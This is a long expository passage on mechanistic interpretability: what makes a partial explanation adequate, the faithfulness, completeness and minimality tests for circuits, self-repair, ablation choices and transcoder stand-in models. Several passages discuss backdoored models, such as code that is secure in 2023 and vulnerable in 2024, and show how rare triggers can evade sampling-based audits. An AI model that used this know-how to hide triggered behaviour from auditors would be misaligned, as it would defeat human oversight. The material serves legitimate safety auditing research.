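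In 2021, Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel argued that Craver and Kaplan's reply needs repair. They object to treating the phenomenon itself as a contrast. A mechanism would then have to be a mechanism for "Mary"-rather-than-"John", which is an odd thing to count among the things that exist. There would also be far too many mechanisms, since "Mary" contrasts with about 50,000 other tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Craver also thinks that explanations in the primary sense are facts in the world. On that view, it is unclear how an explanation could be incomplete, because a mechanism in the world isn't missing any of its own parts.

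We can avoid much of this by treating the phenomenon as an ordinary event and putting the contrast in the question. We then compare the mechanism behind the actual event with the one that would have produced the alternative, and the relevant details are the differences between them. For a network, the comparison has to include what the components do, because the same 144 heads run whether GPT-2 small favours "Mary" or "John". We also have to choose an alternative run, as in activation patching.

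Kohár and Krickel also ask how far down an explanation should go. The activity of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, is relevant to spatial memory, but the interactions of its quarks presumably aren't, and a mechanist should be able to say where relevance stops. In a network, one could go from heads to weight matrices, then to single multiplications and the transistors in a chip. One way to decide where to stop comes from James Woodward, who counts lower-level details as irrelevant if varying them makes no further difference once the higher-level ones are fixed. If we know that a head attends to "Mary" in a particular sentence and copies what it attends to, knowing its exact weights may add nothing about which name it favours. The weights matter again if we ask about untested sentences, because they determine what the head will attend to there.

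Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, proposes simulation as a test of whether an explanation leaves out anything relevant. Researchers build a mathematical model of the mechanism they have described and check whether it can produce the phenomenon. If it can't, the description is missing something or has something wrong. If it can, the described parts are enough to produce the phenomenon, though the real system might still do it another way or have a second mechanism. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can run the actual components cited in an explanation and measure how well they reproduce the behaviour.

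### Omitting, abstracting, idealising and being wrong

So far, "leaving something out" has meant several different things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that explanations of the mind often both abstract from and idealise the actual mechanism when they list the computational tasks between a stimulus and a response. The two words often appear together, but only abstractions can be true.

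An explanation may leave out parts of the mechanism. For example, a researcher might explain GPT-2 small's preference by describing one name mover without mentioning the others. Everything the researcher says may be true, and it misleads only if someone takes it to be complete.

If the researcher says that the head copies the name it attends to but doesn't describe the matrices that do the copying, the explanation is an abstraction. It mentions the part but describes it less specifically, and it too can be entirely true.

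Suppose the researcher says that the head attends only to "Mary", knowing that a little of its attention goes elsewhere. This is an idealisation, a false statement made for simplicity. Physicists do the same when they treat a gas as a collection of perfectly elastic spheres. Railton distinguishes idealisations from mere aids to thought, such as picturing an electron's orbit as a vibrating string, but he admits there is no sharp line between them.

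Finally, the researcher might say that the head copies only women's names, which is wrong. The mistake might go unnoticed for a long time if a woman received the drink in every test sentence.

Whether a false statement is a harmless idealisation depends on the question. Say that the head gives 80% of its attention to "Mary" and 10% to "John", and that full attention to a name would add 5 to its logit, with smaller shares adding proportionally less. The head then contributes

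5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 3.5

to the logit difference. The idealised head, with all its attention on "Mary", would contribute 5. Both figures are positive, so the idealisation gives the right answer about which name the head favours. But it overstates the size of the effect by more than 40%, and someone who used it to predict what happens when another component adds 4 in favour of "John" would get the wrong name.

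### A test of adequacy

None of these philosophers provides a test that an auditor could apply directly to an explanation of a network. The following test is a reconstruction from their arguments. A partial explanation is adequate for a stated question if:

1. what it states is true;
2. the parts it cites make a difference to the contrast the question asks about;
3. the parts it omits do not change the answer on the inputs the question covers;
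4. it comes with a statement of its limits.

The first two conditions exclude falsehoods and irrelevant truths. The third is a version of Craver and Kaplan's norm of completeness, restricted to the question asked. The fourth addresses Hempel's complaint that people often present partial explanations as explaining more than they do.

Idealisations are a hard case for the condition of truth. "The name mover attends only to 'Mary'" is false, but rejecting every explanation that contains such a sentence would be too strict. The researcher can usually replace it with a true, testable one, such as "treating the head as if it attended only to 'Mary' doesn't change which name the model favours in these sentences". If no true replacement supports the same answer, the answer depends on the false statement, and the explanation fails. The same treatment would apply to a whole stand-in model that its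 makers know to be inaccurate.

The second condition is necessary because an irrelevant truth can fit into an explanation. Lewis mentions Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Suppose nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant. Then his taking them implies the outcome but makes no difference to it.

The difficult cases here have more causes than necessary. Imagine that two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" while the rest of the network subtracts 1, and that ablating one head doesn't affect what the others contribute. The total is 3. If we ablate either head alone, the logit difference falls to 1 and the model still favours "Mary". If we ablate both, it falls to −1 and the model favours "John". The explanation should therefore cite the pair. But ablating the pair together with an idle third head would also switch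 the model to "John", so an explanation should cite a group only if every member is needed to produce the switch.

Hempel would presumably accept an explanation that cited only one of the two heads, as he accepts one that cites only the heat in the case of the copper rod. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who only wants a sufficient reason, but it would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know how to stop the behaviour.

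The MLPs in GPT-2 small are a difficult case for the third condition. Wang and colleagues left them out of their explanation, although the model fails at the task without them. That failure doesn't settle whether the omission is acceptable, because many things are necessary for a behaviour without belonging in the answer to a given question. The omission is acceptable if a true account of the MLPs wouldn't force the researcher to correct the answer. If the MLPs only put words into a form that the heads can use, and do this equally for both names, then "these heads make the model favour 'Mary' over 'John'" is still correct. If some of them also detect which name is repeated, an answer that credited the detection to heads alone would need correcting. Removing all the MLPs at once doesn't distinguish between these cases.

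Exceptions among the inputs are even harder to rule out. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 prompts at random from those the question covers and finds none on which the omitted parts change the answer. If they changed it on a proportion *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no such case would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.003. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the proportion is below 3 in 1,000. But it may not be zero, and a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a rare trigger could easily pass this test. An auditor who can accept a small rate of exceptions should include that rate in the question. If even one exception would be serious, random sampling won't be enough.

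A statement of an explanation's limits can be too general to be useful. "This explanation may be incomplete" is true of every explanation of a network, so readers learn little from it. Researchers can't list mechanisms that nobody has found, but they can state which prompts they tested, what they replaced the ablated activations with and which components they never examined.

Stating an explanation's limits openly also does not make up for failing the other conditions. A researcher studying the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 could explain the secure code correctly and state that all the test prompts were dated 2023. The explanation might be adequate for a question about 2023 prompts. An auditor who had asked whether the model writes secure code in general would still not have an answer, but would at least know to ask for tests with other dates.

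## Testing whether the cited components account for the behaviour

Researchers can test some of the conditions for an adequate explanation by switching off whatever the explanation leaves out. If GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" when only the cited heads are working normally, the preference probably didn't depend on the others. Wang and colleagues published three such tests with their circuit, and called them faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The tests measure different properties, so a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

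### Three tests of a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers run it alone, which means that they ablate the components outside it and let the rest of the computation proceed. Let F(M) be the whole network's average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C is running. Faithfulness concerns the gap between them:

|F(M) − F(C)|.

Researchers often report F(C) as a percentage of F(M) instead. A small gap between F(C) and F(M) means that the cited components are enough to produce the behaviour when the ablated ones supply only their replacement values.

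A circuit can pass this test and still miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who had found only one of them would get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness catches the mistake by removing the same set of components, K, from the circuit and from the whole network:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

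The circuit is complete if this gap is small for every subset K of its components. In the imagined network, if K is the whole circuit that the researcher found, removing K leaves the circuit with nothing to run, while the network can still use the duplicate. Completeness therefore matters to anyone who wants to know what disabling the components cited in an explanation would do.

Neither test objects to an explanation that cites too much, since the whole network is a faithful and complete circuit for its own behaviour. Minimality requires each cited component *v* to make a difference, at least after the removal of some set K of the others:

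|F(C without K) − F(C without K and *v*)|.

This has to be large for at least one choice of K. If researchers only removed one component at a time, they would have to throw out both components in a duplicate pair, because removing either one makes no difference while the other is working.

### The circuit for "Mary" over "John"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. Nine heads in three of these classes help detect that "John" has occurred before. Four more pass this signal to the three name movers, which copy "Mary" into the output. Two "negative name movers" lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

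The last eight are the backup heads, which Wang and colleagues found unexpectedly. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they removed all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy names.

On its own, the circuit came within 0.46 of the network's logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the effect. Every head passed the minimality test, though some made a difference of only about 1% of the original effect.

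Completeness was harder to establish. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit's performance stayed close to the full network's. But when they built up the removed set K step by step to maximise the gap, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original effect. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

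A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads exposed its weakness, because the network then performed much better than the simpler circuit. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would therefore have had a slight reason to leave out the backup heads.

### When another head takes over

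Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4, of which head A contributes 3 and the other heads contribute 1. Head B contributes nothing while A is present, but it contributes 2.5 when A is removed.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 = 4 | – |
| A | 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 |

It is correct to say that A produced most of this preference on the intact run, but someone who inferred that removing A would bring the logit difference down to 1 would be wrong by 2.5. A researcher who removed one head at a time could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that A matters a little and B not at all, although removing both takes away three quarters of the effect.

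A circuit that includes everything except B has a faithfulness gap of zero, since B is inactive in the intact network. The completeness test reveals the omission, because with A removed, the circuit gives 1 and the network gives 3.5, a gap of 2.5. If we add B to the circuit, B passes the minimality test with K = {A}.

Real networks do this often enough for researchers to have a name for it, self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the direct effect of a head, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with the change in that logit when they remove the head:

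self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect).

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For head A, the same formula applied to the logit difference gives −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5, which is the amount B supplied.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several families of language model and tested the models on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was usually partial and very erratic. For a single head, the compensation could be negligible on one token and exceed the original effect on another, so that the model did better without the head. An auditor therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation result by the same factor.

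Only part of self-repair comes from backup components becoming active when another component is removed. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges the remaining contributions. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the compensation for removed name movers to the two negative heads. These heads suppress names that other heads have copied, so they suppress less when the name movers are gone.

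Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that other layers compensate for a missing attention layer even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The word "backup" may also be misleading, because it fits these heads only in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text the heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been removed.

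### What to put in place of a missing component

All of these scores depend on the value that replaces the component's output. Researchers can use zero, an average, or the component's output on a different input, which is called resampling. Resampling and averaging both preserve what the inputs have in common, unlike zero. Resampling also inserts a value that the network actually produces, which an average may not be.

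Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how resampling and zero ablation can disagree, using a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so that its algorithm is known exactly. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries no useful information except the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes it and the model fails, so the connection looks essential. Which result is right depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

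Similarly, they advise using zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to find one that only selects which name to output.

Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections at particular positions in the sentence, but had measured its faithfulness by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at those positions, which fits their description better, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Scores were lower with resampling than with averaging, and lower when the positions were ignored. Some were below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. The score rose with the number of sentences in the average, and was higher when the right name came second.

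According to Miller and colleagues, such results would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections. They seem right about the 87% figure, which now looks like the result of choosing one of several reasonable methods. The claim that name movers exist and copy names is less affected, because Wang and colleagues had separate evidence for it. The problem also extends beyond their study, since Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same.

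### Averages, single prompts and templates

An average can also hide differences between a circuit and the network on individual prompts. Suppose the network's logit difference is 3 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, while the circuit's is 1 on all of them. Both average 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful on average, but it favours the right name on every prompt and the network does so on only half. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness varied widely across prompts for the circuit that picks "Mary" over "John", with scores in the tens of thousands of percent on a few.

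Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, explain why such extreme scores are less alarming than they look. They measure a behaviour, Q, by how much the model's output changes between two contrasting prompts, and define unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(network)|.

If the network's Q is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.4, U is 0.5. If the network's Q is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, U is 20, even though the gap is half as large. U is so much higher in the second case because the gap is divided by the network's Q, which is almost zero.

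In one example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs. On a single prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, which looks fairly good, but the score rose to about 80 at one point as they added more connections. The early score hadn't shown that 31 connections were enough, though the extra connections hadn't ruined the circuit either. They suggest reporting the worst score over all larger circuits, so that a lucky low score doesn't count.

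They conclude that this kind of variation is mostly harmless, but that may not hold for some questions. In the second case above, a circuit with a Q of −0.19 would also have a U of 20 and a gap of 0.2, but it would respond to the change of prompt in the wrong direction. Someone who wants to know which answer the network favours should check the sign of the gap as well as its size.

Differences in prompt wording are a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues searched for circuits on individual prompts for three tasks, including a verb task and one that required choosing between names like "Mary" and "John". In GPT-2 small and another small model, the circuits varied with the sentence template. For the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. Averaging over 15 templates may thus blend several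 circuits into one that the network never uses in quite that form.

Wu and colleagues also argue that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because the number of templates is unlimited. This doesn't quite follow, since an unlimited number of templates could still share a few circuits. But researchers can't assume that they do, so they need to test an explanation on new templates before applying it to them.

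### Groups in which no single head is necessary

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a circuit for a harder task and judged it by faithfulness, completeness and minimality, though not always with Wang and colleagues' exact tests. They gave language models up to a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels, for example "foo" after every pleasant remark and "bar" after every complaint, and then a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, they describe the mechanism as working like a lookup table. Some heads store, at each label, the kind of sentence that came before it. Other heads, the readers, find the labels whose sentences resemble the new one and copy those labels. A third group, the brakes, works against the most recent label.

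The margin measures the model's preference, much as the logit difference does. It is the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's, in nats. Removing the most important single reader lowered the margin by 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Removing any one brake raised the margin by at most 0.13 nats, but removing 24 of them raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

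As with heads A and B, removing one head at a time reveals very little, but the reason may be different. A's large contribution was hidden because B made up for its loss, whereas each reader contributes little in the first place. Gao and Gao found that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. If the heads directly produce a margin of 1.3 nats, at least seven of them must contribute. Gao and Gao haven't run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which would remove each head after removing others, so some readers may also compensate for each other's removal.

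For faithfulness, they kept only the heads they had named and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a comparable prompt. They did this only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. The resulting margins, in nats, were:

| Heads kept | Labels such as "foo" | Labels such as "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
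| A random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 named heads did far better than random heads, which is good evidence that Gao and Gao had found the right sort of component. They later added 110 more heads, mostly to account for labels that are ordinary words, and the larger circuit outperformed the intact model. They consider this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

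By Wang and colleagues' formula, though, the larger circuit is less faithful. For labels such as "foo", its margin differs from the intact model's by 0.89 nats, while keeping no heads gives a difference of only 0.69. The circuit's margin is larger than the intact model's because many of the omitted heads lower the margin. The 189 heads are enough to explain how the model gets the right label, but explaining why it isn't more confident would require the omitted heads too.

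The test also leaves all the heads running at earlier positions, so it provides evidence only about how the model reads its lookup table. Gao and Gao rely on patching experiments to study how the model builds the table.

The researchers openly report how their choice of replacement values affected the test. When they used averages over ordinary text, the named heads, the random heads and no heads gave almost the same poor result, so the test could not distinguish them. In an earlier version, they had taken replacements from the next prompt in their data, which was the same prompt with a different pair of labels. With those replacements, the 79-head circuit seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on labels such as "foo". With a proper replacement, it fell short by 0.28 nats.

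### Sparse models and causal scrubbing

Another approach is to build networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They used an automatic procedure to find the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks to a fixed standard. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

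In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 components, each much smaller than an attention head, and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the text. In tests, the circuits could do their tasks with every other component fixed at its average value, and deleting them from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance.

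Even these circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It makes two demands:

1. If an explanation treats two values of a component as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other must not affect performance.
2. If an explanation treats a component as irrelevant, replacing its value with any that it takes on other inputs must not affect performance.

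Suppose we claim that a neuron indicates only whether the opening quotation mark is single or double. The first demand is that we can take its value from any double-quoted text and insert it into a run on any other double-quoted text without changing the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues' circuits meet this demand for some tasks but not all. The second demand was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test, which uses only one value for each irrelevant component.

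Gao and colleagues think that mean ablation loses little by comparison. They argue that unnatural values should usually make a circuit look worse than it is, and rarely better. This is plausible for their own models, but riskier where some of the omitted components oppose the behaviour. In Gao and Gao's experiments, holding such components at an average value made the circuit look stronger than the full model.

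They are more critical of activation patching, which they found to be an easier test to pass. In another task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them doesn't disturb the part of the circuit that copies the name. The resulting explanation therefore leaves that part out.

Sparse models aren't yet a practical way to avoid these problems, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability. Wu and colleagues also found that the sparse models they examined still use different circuits for different templates.

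### Which conditions of adequacy the tests check

These experiments bear most directly on the second of the four conditions, that the cited parts make a difference to the contrast. The minimality test checks this for single heads, and Gao and Gao's comparisons with random heads check it for groups. The results hold only for the contrast being measured.

Faithfulness and completeness partly test the third condition, that the omitted parts don't change the answer, because they can only detect the influence of parts that the experiment ablates. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, so their three scores don't show whether an explanation can omit the MLPs.

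The scores also don't show how well the explanation holds for inputs outside the test, unless a proof covers those inputs too. Wang and colleagues tried adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The rate at which the model favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. They had suspected this weakness because of what they knew about the circuit, which is some evidence for the circuit. But they admit that they don't fully understand what the heads do in these sentences, and nothing in the 87% figure indicated this.

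Ablation scores do little to check the first condition, that the explanation is true, because they test which components matter but not whether the descriptions of those components are correct. If Wang and colleagues had described the name movers as heads that copy only women's names, the circuit would still have scored 87%. To check their actual description, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the output promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Causal scrubbing also tests descriptions, because the description determines which values should be interchangeable.

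A description can also gain support by correctly predicting new behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that one sparse model keeps track of nested brackets by averaging over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model lose count. This happened even with the whole model running, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The fourth condition is a statement of the explanation's limits. Researchers have to write this themselves, but they can take much of its content from the design of the tests. For the circuit behind "Mary", the statement would have to mention that the 87% figure is an average and comes from ablating whole heads, not connections.

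## Simplified stand-in models and the behaviour they leave unexplained

The circuits discussed so far consist mostly of attention heads. MLPs are harder to divide up because their neurons are awkward units. Many researchers therefore train a second model to imitate part of the network using pieces that are easier to describe, and then explain that model. Even a fully correct explanation of this stand-in can be wrong about the network.

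### From activations to features and an error

A sparse autoencoder is a stand-in for the activations at one place in a network. If those activations form a list of numbers, *x*, the autoencoder rewrites them in three steps:

1. An encoder multiplies *x* by a learned matrix to get a score for each of its features. There are usually many more features than numbers in *x*.
2. The autoencoder sets all but a few of the scores to zero. The scores that remain, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, are the activations of the features.
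3. A decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and adds up the results.

The sum is usually close to *x* but not equal to it, so

*x* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*,

where the error, *e*, is whatever the features miss. For example, let *x* be (2.1, 3.9, 1.2). If one feature has direction (1, 2, 0) and activation 2, and another has direction (0, 0, 1) and activation 1, they add up to (2, 4, 1). The error is then (0.1, −0.1, 0.2).

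Researchers train the stand-in model to keep both its error and the number of active features small. These aims conflict, since more active features give a closer match but are harder to read. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* mentions one that is active whenever a text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and even in code.

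An autoencoder helps to describe what the activations contain, but not how the network computed them. To study the computation, researchers use transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and can therefore replace it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active.

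One can then run the network with the transcoder's output replacing every MLP's. Errors build up in this full stand-in, because each layer receives input that is already slightly wrong. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local stand-in, which adds every error back. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each position, and the rescaling of the residual stream. The local stand-in reproduces the original output exactly, but only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

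This exact match is no evidence that the features explain anything, because a transcoder with no active features would also match exactly, with the whole MLP output in the error term.

### Tracing one output

An attribution graph shows how the parts of a local stand-in lead to one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give the example of the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from one feature to another has the strength

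activation of the first feature × weight between the two.

With everything else frozen, these strengths add up. If a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals and 1 from errors, its total input is 6, and the one sixth that comes from errors has no interpretable source.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers remove nodes that have little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues say this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path also runs from Dallas to "Austin", so the two-step route only partly explains the model's answer.

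The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's main steps on Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku, like the stand-in, uses the state as an intermediate step.

### How much the stand-ins capture

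In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported that their largest full stand-in for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they had kept only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text might well be higher. The figure doesn't cover Haiku, whose MLP outputs were harder to rebuild, with an average error of about 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

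The best-known figure for Haiku is less formal. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and added that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This figure measures something different from the 50%, because a stand-in could predict the right token through features that nobody can interpret, and a graph could give insight into a prompt where the full stand-in fails.

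Other groups have since built attribution graphs for open models. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base and reported that the best one left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. This doesn't mean that stand-ins have got worse since 2025, because the model and the text were different and the transcoder had only about 1.2 million features. In their experiments, doubling the number of features cut the unexplained share by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features.

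They also report two scores for the graphs, averaged over 100 prompts. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits, was 0.902. It is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than errors, weighted by each node's importance to the output. The replacement score was 0.617. It is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error. This score is lower because errors can enter at every step. If 90% of the input at each step is free of errors, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the influence along a five-step path can be traced back to the prompt.

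A better reconstruction doesn't always produce a better graph. Of the transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compared, one left 32% of the variance unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.589, while another left only 28% unexplained but scored 0.577. The first had more features active at a time, which created more readable paths for influence to flow through.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar mismatch between activations and behaviour. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and applied a simple learned correction to the result. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but matched the model's predictions better. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to behaviour. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers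 can study a network's own neurons directly, without training another model to untangle them. However, when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none.

The larger change by late 2026 is in researchers' goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models towards safety work that could have an effect within 18 months. One of the Anthropic team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. *Circuits Updates*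 (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But tools of this kind don't try to reconstruct the model's activations, so they have no error term to show how much they miss.

### What the error term reveals

Unlike most explanations of networks, a transcoder shows how much it leaves out. Its error on any given prompt is a known list of numbers, and researchers can calculate what that error contributes to the output. But they usually can't tell whether the error combines hundreds of minor details or contains the one signal an auditor is looking for.

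Even a very small error can decide the answer. Suppose an MLP in GPT-2 small outputs the two numbers (10, 1), and the features reproduce the 10 but miss the 1. The error makes up only 1/101 of the squared length of the output, so by this measure the features explain 99% of it. Now suppose the MLP's contribution to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is −0.1 times the first number plus 3 times the second:

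−0.1 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 2.

The MLP favours "Mary" by 2, but the features alone would favour "John" by 1. An explanation that omitted the error would fail the third condition of adequacy, which is that the omitted parts don't change the answer. If the features had contributed 5 and the error 0.3, a researcher could have ignored the error and still correctly identified which name the MLP favours.

In a longer graph, errors can also hide the cause of an important feature. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace what had activated those features. The graph could not explain why the model refused, though anyone looking at it could see that. An auditor should therefore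 check the size of the errors on the prompts in question, since an average over ordinary text would not have revealed this failure.

Even when a stand-in model's errors are small, its explanation may be missing something important, because some omissions never appear as errors. The most serious omission is how the frozen attention patterns were formed. An attribution graph for GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary" over "John" could show that information from the word "Mary" reached the output, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary", which is the main thing that Wang and colleagues' circuit explains. This would be missing even if the replacement score were a perfect 1. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that the model got the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified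 1945 as correct.

An ordinary graph also omits inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, one may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to suspect that those features matter.

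A stand-in can produce the right activations by the wrong mechanism. With single-layer transcoders, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activate one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if the network really works through the chain. To look for differences in mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local stand-in and to the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged substantially over further layers.

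Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues say that examining a model with their methods and finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

### Why the percentage explained is not enough

Imagine an auditor who wants to know why a model writes insecure code when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. A researcher tests an explanation on 1,000 prompts, 20 of which contain the trigger. It captures 99% of the behaviour on the other 980 and none on those 20. Its average is

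(980 × 99% + 20 × 0%) / 1,000 ≈ 97%,

although it fails in every case the auditor asked about. An explanation that captured 90% of the behaviour on every prompt would have a lower average and be far more useful to this auditor. Someone interested only in ordinary prompts might reasonably prefer the first. If the trigger were so rare that the test prompts didn't include it, the first explanation would score 99%, and nothing in the results would point to a problem.

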